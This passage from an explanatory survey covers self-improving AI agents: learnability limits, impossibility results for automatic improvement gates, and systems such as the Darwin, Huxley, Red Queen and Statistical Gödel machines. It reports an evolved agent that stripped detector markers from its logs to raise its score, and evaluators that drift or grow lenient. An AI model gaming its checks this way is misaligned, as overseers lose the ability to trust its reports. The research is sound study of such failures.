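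A self-modifying agent moves from one class to another, so Wang and colleagues consider the union of all the classes it might reach. They prove that PAC learnability is preserved if and only if this union has a finite VC dimension. They show that a finite dimension is sufficient by applying the usual guarantee to the union as a single large class, and that it is necessary by using the standard result that a class of infinite VC dimension is not PAC learnable.

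The union of the agent's classes can have infinite dimension even if each class has a small one, so limiting each class separately is not enough. Suppose each type system allows just one rule, which sounds the alarm at the minutes on a particular finite list. Each class then has dimension 0. But the union contains a rule for every finite list, so it can label any finite set of minutes in any way, and its dimension is infinite. If the sensor agent's rules depend only on the latest reading, the union's dimension is at most 256, because a reading has 256 possible values. The dimension can become infinite when the rules can also use the time or the whole history.

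Wang and colleagues then show how a sensible-looking utility function can destroy learnability. The function rewards the agent for fitting its current data and adds a small bonus for a more expressive class. Suppose the agent can always find an edit that raises the VC dimension by at least one without worsening the fit. Each such edit increases the agent's utility, so the agent approves it, and after t edits the dimension has risen by at least t.

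With polynomials, each edit raises the degree by one. Once the degree reaches 999, the agent can fit any labels on 1,000 different points, even labels chosen by coin tosses. A perfect fit is then no evidence that it will predict the next point correctly. The agent approves each edit only after proving that the edit increases utility, but unlike a Gödel machine, it counts only the immediate increase. Without the bonus, an agent that required a strict gain would stop raising the degree once it fitted its data perfectly, though new, noisy data could make it start again.

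If the VC dimension is infinite, changing the learning algorithm cannot restore the guarantee. Moving to another general-purpose computer doesn't affect the guarantee, but moving to one with a small fixed memory can destroy it. For example, a machine with 256 memory states cannot store every threshold k if k can be any whole number, even though the threshold rules have a VC dimension of only 1.

Wang and colleagues propose an approval rule that does preserve the guarantee. The new predictor must beat the old one on separate test data by more than the sampling error plus a margin, and the new class must lie within a family whose VC dimension has a fixed limit. The agent must choose this family before it sees the test data. With high probability, every approved edit then lowers the true error rate by at least the margin. If the agent starts with an error rate of 30%, the best predictor in the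 family has 10%, and the margin is one percentage point, the agent can make at most 20 edits.

The probability of failure covers the whole series, however long, because one statistical bound applies to every predictor in the family at once. The 63% calculation therefore doesn't apply to errors of this kind. But the agent must not weaken the approval rule, and anything that protects the rule needs protection too. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this regress. They also assume that examples are independent and come from an unchanging source, an assumption that real temperature readings violate. An agent that changes its types and estimator together needs a limit on everything the two can express jointly, since separate limits may not be enough.

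*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the theorem to human oversight. If an agent can expand what it expresses without limit, a finite number of corrections may eventually stop generalising to new cases.

### A weaker guarantee for a growing language

An agent with an unlimited language can still learn, but with a weaker guarantee. NTUA's *Nonuniform Learnability* (2018) considers the same polynomials with no limit on their degree. This class has infinite VC dimension, so it is not PAC learnable, but it is non-uniformly learnable, meaning that the number of examples needed may also depend on which predictor the learner is trying to match. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) explain in *Nonuniform Learnability* that this is a strict relaxation of the usual requirement.

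A class of yes-or-no predictors is non-uniformly learnable exactly when it is a countable union of classes with finite VC dimension. A digital agent's edits are finite strings, so it can reach only countably many classes. If each has finite VC dimension, some learner can non-uniformly learn their union, but not one that rewards itself for expressiveness.

One that works is a learner that penalises length. In the version that Sutherland (2024), in *Nonuniform Learning*, derives, the learner picks the predictor h that minimises

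error on the data + √(|h| ln 2 / 2m),

where |h| is the length of h in bits and m is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, a 40-bit predictor has a penalty of 3.7 percentage points, and a 4,000-bit predictor has one of 37. The longer predictor can win only if it reduces the error by more than 33 points. As data accumulates, the penalties shrink and the agent can afford longer predictors.

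The drawback of this freedom is that the agent doesn't know how much data it needs. If the best predictor takes a million bits to describe, the agent may need millions of examples to find it, and it can't tell in advance whether such a predictor exists. For polynomials, the penalty for not knowing the right degree is small because it depends only on the logarithm of the degree.

The agent must also fix its measure of length before seeing the data. Sutherland compares this with contests to write the shortest program for a task, which by default forbid any programming language created after the contest began. An agent that revises its own language would constantly break this rule if it measured length in the revised language. The guarantee still holds if the agent keeps measuring every predictor's length in its original language, counting the definitions of any new types the predictor uses.

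Wang and colleagues' theorem correctly gives the condition under which one strong guarantee fails, but learning may still be possible when that guarantee is lost. The danger comes from expanding the language without penalizing the expansion.

### Whether a fixed set of changes runs out

Keeping the reachable set fixed also has a drawback, because the agent eventually runs out of improvements. If quality starts at V₀ and cannot exceed B, later gains can total at most B − V₀, so they must shrink towards zero. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues use this to distinguish agents with a fixed set of reachable changes, which must level off, from those whose set expands. An expanding set is necessary for gains to continue at a steady rate, but it isn't sufficient, because it could still yield gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which never add up to more than 1.

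They compare a coding agent to a craftsman whose hands stay the same but whose workshop can change. The hands are the trained model, and the workshop is its scaffold, which consists of the tools, tests and prompts around the model. They suggest that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the reachable set without retraining the model. On this view, an auditor who checks only whether the model has changed could miss a series of important revisions. They still assume that the unchanged model sets some final limit.

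The paper's data fit this account but do not test it. On a public benchmark, agents gained less from each further round of revision. In 401 real development sessions, the amount of code changed also fell from one commit to the next. But the same decline appears in 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools, so a fixed reachable set may not be the cause. The paper proposes, but does not run, an experiment that would hold the model fixed and add tools one at a time.

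For the sensor agent, the entropy of the source limits how much any new type can save. If the even readings are independent and equally likely, the agent can save at most one bit per reading. Errors of evaluation matter more near this limit. After a week of readings, a measured code length may still be uncertain by 0.22 bits. An edit that saves 0.01 bits is then hard to tell from one that adds 0.01 bits, and an agent that keeps approving edits without requiring a margin of improvement will approve many of both.

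### Why no gate can catch every improvement

All these rules judge an edit by some test, and the test itself could be the source of error. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that an automatic gate that always reaches a decision on a proposed successor cannot accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else.

In the simplest case, a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0. Otherwise it scores 0.

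1. Let p be the current program, which outputs 0 and so scores 0.
2. Construct a candidate, q, that runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.
3. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0, so the gate has accepted something that is not an improvement.
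4. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1, so the gate has rejected a genuine improvement.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that makes the gate fail. They also extend the result to an easier task, in which a search program is given the code that generates proposals and only has to return one improvement if any exists. The generator can offer copies of p and a single candidate that scores 0 if the search program picks it and 1 otherwise, so the search program fails either way.

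Making the gate's decisions random does not avoid the theorem. If a gate that tosses coins were right at least two-thirds of the time on every proposal, a deterministic program could simulate every possible sequence of tosses and take the majority answer. That program would be the gate that the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to find but doesn't remove it. The theorem applies only to fully automatic procedures, so it doesn't cover a gate that consults a human.

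A gate can easily meet either requirement alone. It can reject every edit to avoid accepting bad ones, or accept every edit to avoid missing good ones. A gate that demands a proof, as a Gödel machine does, can be safe and still accept some edits, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many improvements.

The impossibility no longer holds if the gate has limits it can compute in advance. Suppose it receives a finite number of proposals, stops generating each one after a set time, and scores a candidate only on what it does within T steps. The gate can then run every candidate and return one that beats the current program, if one exists. The earlier trick fails because a candidate that runs the gate inside itself needs more than T steps and therefore scores 0.

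The sensor agent already works under such limits, since each forecast is due within a minute and the agent can score only a finite number of forecasts. It can therefore identify every edit that improves its measured score, but not every edit that serves its aims.

### A score that rises while performance falls

Moser and colleagues use an example to show how far the gate's score can diverge from the true score. A program has ten tasks, and its true score is the number it eventually gets right. The gate counts only correct answers that arrive before a time limit. In each round, the new version solves one more task in time but gives a wrong answer on another task that the previous version solved slowly.

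| Round | Correct in time (the gate's score) | Correct but too slow | Wrong | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every version, although each is worse than the one before. With 2k tasks, the gate's score rises by one in each of k rounds while the true score falls by one, so half the tasks are lost by the end. Every acceptance is correct by the gate's own standard, so reducing its error rate would not help. The example does not require an adversary or a program that refers to itself.

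Something similar could happen if a sensor agent scores its edits on forecasts for the next hour but its designers also want forecasts for the next week. Each edit might make the hourly forecasts a little better and the weekly ones much worse. As in Tětek and colleagues' example, the evaluation gives little or no weight to what gets worse.

A longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues suggest using a short limit for each round and occasionally a longer one. They do not establish how fast performance could fall if the agent learned when the longer tests took place.

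### Recursive metalearning

A guarantee about the whole course of learning might avoid some of these problems, because it would not depend on judging each edit correctly. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has sketched one, which she calls recursive metalearning. Her agents have hypotheses about both the world and the outputs of programs. These hypotheses need only satisfy consistency conditions weak enough for an agent with limited computing power to learn them.

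Kosoy states the goal in terms of regret, which is roughly the reward an agent loses by having to learn that a hypothesis is true instead of knowing it from the start. In her scheme, each hypothesis comes with a prior over refinements, which are more detailed hypotheses that the agent could later learn. A program represents this prior, and Kosoy uses it to construct a "metahypothesis", which asserts that the belief the program represents is true. Such an assertion can refer to beliefs about programs, so she uses a fixed-point theorem to show that it has a consistent meaning.

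An agent counts as recursively metalearning if it meets two conditions:

- Its regret is suitably small for every hypothesis in its class, with more regret allowed for more complex hypotheses.
- For every hypothesis in the class, the class also contains the matching metahypothesis, which is at most moderately more complex.

Together, these conditions are meant to ensure that the agent can use what it learns to learn better. In the earlier example, an agent that discovers that the sensor reverses its binary digits should undo the reversal and switch to a prior suited to temperatures. It should then find the pattern of small changes almost as quickly as if it had used that prior all along. This addresses the problem of types and estimators that are useful only together, because learning a hypothesis also changes how the agent searches for the next one.

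Most of the work of turning this into a theorem remains. Kosoy does not specify how small the regret must be, and she has not proved that any efficient agent meets both conditions for a rich class of hypotheses. The theorem would also guarantee little in a world that no hypothesis in the class describes.

Irreversible mistakes are another problem, because an agent cannot learn from a revision that destroys its ability to learn. Kosoy tentatively suggests letting the agent study its own beliefs by running them as programs before it acts. The agent might then learn a simple rule for identifying safe actions, which cause no long-term loss, and experiment only with those actions. She expects that efficient algorithms exist for sufficiently simple rules, but this too is a sketch rather than a proof.

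## What happens when tests take the place of proofs?

For most changes to a complex program, nobody can supply the proof that a Gödel machine requires. An agent can instead make the change, measure the result and keep the change if it scores well. Schmidhuber's earlier systems worked this way, but they had to search through low-level code or network weights, as Ren, Chen and colleagues recount in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Language models have made the approach more practical because they can read a program and propose sensible edits.

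### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A new testing tool might seem certain to help a coding agent, but it can also confuse the language model that has to use it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replace proof with a benchmark. Their agent consists of a frozen language model and the Python code around it, which holds its prompts, tools and working methods. The agent can rewrite only the Python code. Starting from one simple agent, the system repeats these steps:

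1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The system tests this child on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if the child can still edit code. The best children face another 140.
4. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

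A Gödel machine would never install a version it expected to do worse. The Darwin machine keeps such versions because a later edit may build on them. Two ancestors of its best agent had drops in their scores.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that the search had not used. With that model, the starting agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

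Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. When the original agent wrote every edit, scores improved but soon levelled off. When the system kept only its latest version instead of an archive, one bad edit made later improvements harder. The full system beat both controls on both benchmarks, so keeping an archive and letting improved agents write the next edits both helped.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop its language model from claiming to have used tools it had not used. Their detector searched the agent's logs for special markers. One agent disobeyed its instructions and removed the markers, which raised its score because the detector had nothing left to find. The sensor agent could cheat in the same way if it could edit its record of raw readings.

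### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent that scores well on a benchmark may still be poor at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, judge each agent by its clade, which is the agent together with all its descendants. They define its clade-metaproductivity, CMP, as

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ], with the maximum over every a′ in the clade of a when the search ends.

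Here U is the share of tasks that an agent solves. CMP is therefore the expected score of the best agent that the search will eventually find in the clade. It depends on agents that do not exist yet, so the Huxley machine estimates it by pooling the clade's test results so far.

Suppose one agent passes 4 tests out of 10 and its two children pass 8 and 9 out of 10. Its clade has passed 21 of 30, or 70%. Another agent passes 6 out of 10, but its two children pass only 3 each, so its clade has passed 12 of 30, or 40%. The Darwin machine would tend to select the second agent as a parent, while the Huxley machine would tend to select the first.

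Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the exact CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, under four assumptions:

- Only the final agent's score matters.
- An agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when the test takes place or what happened before.
- Finding proofs costs nothing.
- Every self-modification uses exactly one unit of the budget.

These assumptions remove much of what made the original problem hard. A sensor agent has to issue forecasts while it improves, so its bad versions do some harm. The theorem also does not establish how close the pooled estimate comes to the exact CMP. The support for the estimate is experimental. Its correlation with later success was 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot, compared with 0.27 to 0.44 for the measures that two earlier systems used.

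On the same 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley machine's best agent solved 34, the Darwin machine's best agent solved 32, and the best agent from a third system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, solved 30. A lead of two tasks could easily be luck. The Huxley machine also used less than half as much computing time as the Darwin machine.

### Better evidence for each edit

The Darwin and Huxley machines usually base an edit on one failed attempt at a task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) adds two kinds of comparison. The agent can compare its own attempts at two different tasks, or compare its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another lineage at the same task.

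Suppose a task relies on eight parts of the program and one of them is faulty. An agent that picks a part to repair at random has a 1 in 8 chance of finding the fault. If a second task failed because of the same fault and shares only two of those parts, the chance rises to 1 in 2. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified model, provided that the comparison between tasks is sound. In a real program, two tasks may fail for unrelated reasons, and comparing them would then mislead the agent.

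The Mendel machine, using the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, raised its Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. The Darwin machine's 30.7% is not a fair comparison, because that machine used a different language model.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) makes a better-controlled comparison, testing the Huxley machine's selection rule against a new rule with the same language models, test problems and number of evaluations. The new rule predicts an edit's value before running it, from the parent's score and eight numbers that describe the text of the edit. With GPT-4o on 100 unseen programming problems, the starting agent averaged 81.2% over twelve runs, the Huxley rule reached 85.1% and the new rule 87.0%. The 95% interval for the difference between the two rules runs from −0.87 to 4.70 points, so the new rule may be no better. Choosing the best of 96 trial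 edits without further search gave 82.8%.

### Putting the evaluator inside the loop

In all these systems the benchmark stays the same while the agents improve. *Who evaluates the evaluator* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) compares such an agent to a student who studies only for one exam. Once every candidate does well, the scores no longer help the search choose among them. When the researchers let an AI system write scientific papers for a fixed AI reviewer, the reviewer ended up accepting all 75 papers in the validation set.

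*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes an alternative in which the evaluator improves too. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep evolving because their competitors do. Of the systems in this line of work, this system comes closest to an agent that revises its own entropy estimator.

Each version in the archive is a shared body of code that contains agents for the task, evaluators, and a meta-agent that edits them all. The search runs in epochs:

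1. The system freezes one evaluator, which scores the task agents until the next checkpoint.
2. Meanwhile, the meta-agents produce new task agents and new evaluators. The system tests the new evaluators on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers.
3. At the checkpoint, the evaluator with the best cautious score on the anchor takes over. A tie keeps the current one.
4. If the evaluator changes, the system erases every score that depended on the old one and recalculates its rankings.

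The anchor comes from outside the search and differs by task.

| What the agents write | What the evaluator decides | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| scientific papers | accept or reject | papers with known accept or reject decisions |
| Olympiad proofs | a mark from 0 to 7 | proofs that humans have marked |
| code for Polyglot | accept or reject a change | code changes with human verdicts |
| code for DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks | accept or reject a change | code changes that passed or failed the tests |

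The cautious score is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, where S and F count the evaluator's right and wrong answers on the anchor. An evaluator with 8 right out of 10 scores about 0.53. One with 70 right out of 100 scores about 0.62, so it would rank higher despite its lower accuracy, because there is more evidence for it.

The method depends on erasing old scores when the evaluator changes. In a control that kept them, the ranking of agents barely changed, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between the old and new rankings, because the search still relied on the old evaluator's scores. The sensor agent would have the same problem if it ranked its types by how much uncertainty an old estimator had attributed to them.

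Erasure means testing some agents again. To limit this repetition, the checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. With a budget of 12,288 evaluations, this schedule requires at most about 24,600 repeat scorings, while allowing a change after every evaluation could require about 75 million.

### What the anchor guarantees

Suppose the anchor has N equally weighted examples and the system compares evaluators on all of them. Every promotion then raises the number of correct answers by at least one, so there can be at most N promotions. If the system instead estimates each evaluator's accuracy to within η, the evaluator it selects has a true accuracy on the anchor at most 2η below the best candidate's. As long as earlier evaluators remain among the candidates, these errors do not add up over many promotions.

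The anchor also limits what the evaluator can learn. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift if the anchor is weak or biased, and that a good anchor confines them to the distinctions it already contains. They suggest adding objectives and using the anchor only as a safeguard.

They tried this with AI reviewers, which tend to be too lenient towards AI-written papers. One reviewer from a search with a fixed evaluator accepted such papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. After replacing a reviewer, the system collected the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. A quarter of the new score came from rejecting these papers, and the rest came from accuracy on the anchor. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the papers in a held-out set of real submissions and about 30% of AI-written ones. Its accuracy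 on the real submissions was 80%, compared with 88% for the lenient reviewer.

This objective assumes that the AI-written papers deserved rejection. If some were good, the system rewarded the new reviewer for mistakes. Equal acceptance rates are only fair if the two groups of papers are equally good, and no human expert judged the AI-written ones.

### How well the Red Queen machine worked

On DeepSWE, which had only 28 held-out tasks, the Red Queen machine's best coding agent solved 23 (82.1%) and the best agent from a search with a fixed evaluator solved 21 (75.0%). On Polyglot, they solved 119 (71.7%) and 116 (69.9%) of 166 tasks, but the Red Queen machine's search used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens.

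In DeepSWE, it is doubtful that better evaluation produced the better coder. The code reviewer was replaced 11 times, and its score on the anchor rose from 0.03 to 0.48. But every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the code changes that failed the tests, so their verdicts gave the search almost no information. The search produced its winning coder after only three of the replacements. The gain may have come from shared code instead, since 83% of the accepted code edits either affected parts that the coder and reviewer shared or changed both roles.

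The last reviewer was better than the earlier ones at telling passing changes from failing ones, but it also rejected many more passing changes. Among 337 changes that both it and an earlier reviewer had judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones and 47% of the passing ones, while the earlier reviewers had accepted 85% and 89%.

Evidence for the method is stronger in paper writing, where no automatic test exists. Four AI reviewers accepted an average of 21.8% of papers from the fixed-evaluator search and 38.8% from the Red Queen machine, at a similar cost. One of the four was the Red Queen machine's own reviewer, but without it the average still rises from about 26% to 42%. But the reviewers disagreed widely. One accepted 86% of the best Red Queen writer's papers and another accepted 5%, so the higher average may partly reflect a style that some AI reviewers like.

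In proof writing, the best Red Queen agent averaged 4.33 marks out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the fixed-evaluator search and 4.07 for a hand-designed system. The Red Queen search used about four times as many tokens as the fixed-evaluator search. The hand-designed system earned full marks on 55.0% of proofs, compared with 48.3% for the Red Queen agent. Without the Red Queen machine's own grader on the panel, the agent's average fell to 4.03, about level with the hand-designed system's 4.08.

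The sensor agent would use its stored raw readings as the anchor. It would have one advantage over the Red Queen machine, because it gets new readings every minute. The Red Queen machine reuses the same hundred or so examples at every checkpoint, which gives later evaluators more chances to win by luck.

### A lifetime allowance for errors

The risk that at least one score is too high by luck grows with each promotion. If each evaluator's true accuracy has at most a 5% chance of being below its cautious score, the Red Queen machine's analysis guarantees only at least a 45% chance that none of the 11 scores in the DeepSWE search was too high. That guaranteed chance falls to zero after 20 promotions.

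Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, instead fix a total allowance, α, for the agent's whole life. Each test of a proposed edit uses up part of it. In their original schedule, the k-th test may wrongly accept an edit with a probability of at most

α_k = 6α / (π²k²).

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the shares never add up to more than α, however many tests the agent runs. Rejected edits use up their share too.

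The table gives the shares for α = 0.05. Its last column gives a number of observations that is enough for a standard test to accept an edit at least 90% of the time, if the edit improves the score by 0.05 on average and the difference on a single observation can range from −1 to 1.

| Test | Share of the allowance | Paired observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.030 | 9,200 |
| 2nd | 0.0076 | 11,100 |
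| 10th | 0.0003 | 15,200 |
| 100th | 0.000003 | 20,700 |

The required evidence grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the share. But an agent that cannot collect more data for later tests will miss many small improvements. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, an agent limited to 512 observations detects a modest gain 28.7% of the time at the usual 5% level. At the stricter level that a slightly different schedule allows for the tenth test, it detects the same gain only 4.6% of the time, and no test at that level could detect it more than 14.6% of the time.

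One of their tests works like a series of bets. The agent starts with a stake of 1 and bets a fraction λ of it on each observation. If the candidate beats the current version by X, the stake is multiplied by 1 + λX. When the candidate is no better, the stake does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α_k is at most α_k. At the tenth test, the agent accepts the edit if the stake reaches about 3,300. The agent can check after every observation without weakening the guarantee. The sensor agent could set X to the bits saved on each reading, divided by the largest possible saving.

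If every test is valid, the probability that the agent ever accepts an edit that is not an improvement is at most α. The rule requires an improvement because edits that are only about as good as the current version may each be slightly worse than the last, and these losses add up. Jean Feng and colleagues studied this problem in medical prediction software in 2021 and called it "bio-creep".

Wu and colleagues' experiments show how many more evaluations this caution requires. In one, an agent adjusted the settings of a numerical calculation over 40 rounds. When it relied on a quick check of eight examples, 76.5% of 2,000 runs accepted at least one edit that did not help. With the lifetime allowance, no run did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the agent needed about nine times as many evaluations. However, testing every edit at the ordinary 5% level also produced no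 errors and needed fewer evaluations than the allowance.

In simulations with weaker signals, the allowance reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were edits that made no difference, and the agent also missed some useful ones. The only test on a real learning system covered two edits to the training of an image classifier. The agent accepted one that raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points. It rejected the other, which had seemed to gain 0.4 points during development but gained nothing on fresh samples.

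The allowance can also stop improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of evidence from any one test has a fixed limit, the expected number of edits the agent ever accepts is finite. To keep improving, the agent must be able to gather stronger evidence for later tests. It must not reset k after a restart, because that would give it an unjustified new allowance.

### What these systems leave fixed

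*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) lets a language model rewrite both a program and its own strategy for editing that program. The model's scores rose by up to 39.3 percentage points on text-based games of moderate difficulty, but did not improve on NetHack, which was too hard for it. Zhou still keeps the outermost layer fixed, and every other system in this line of work has a similar boundary.

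| System | What it can rewrite | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin, Huxley and Mendel machines | the code around the language model | the model, the search rules and the benchmark |
| Red Queen machine | task agents, evaluators and the meta-agent | the model, the anchor, the promotion rule and the software that runs the search |
| Hierarchical Self-Improvement | the code around the model and the strategy for editing it | the model, the code that revises the strategy, and the evaluation |
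| Statistical Gödel Machine | a model, its training procedure or its task code | the evaluator, access to the test data, the acceptance test and the error account |

The fixed parts make the tests possible. Each system can run every candidate on a limited set of tasks. The theorem that no automatic gate can recognise every genuine improvement doesn't apply, but only because the tests measure improvement more narrowly. The candidates also answer the same questions in the same format. For example, a reviewer may change its reasons for accepting a paper, but its verdict is still "accept" or "reject". None of these experiments covers a change of types that alters which outcomes the agent can express.

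Tests are also of little help in revising a logic. An agent that accepts edits based on test scores avoids the Löbian obstacle because it does not need to trust its successor's proofs. However, no test score can show that a stronger set of axioms is consistent.

The Red Queen machine's proof grader comes closest to such a revision, because it decides what counts as an acceptable proof and the search rewrote its standards. One edit made it give credit to proofs that cite standard results only briefly. The grader is checked only against human marks, which the best grader matched exactly 67.3% of the time in a separate test on 548 proofs. A grader whose new standard allowed an invalid step could still be promoted if none of the proofs it was checked on contained that step. Milawa would reject a proof checker with the same flaw, because the fidelity claim must cover every formula the new checker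 could accept.
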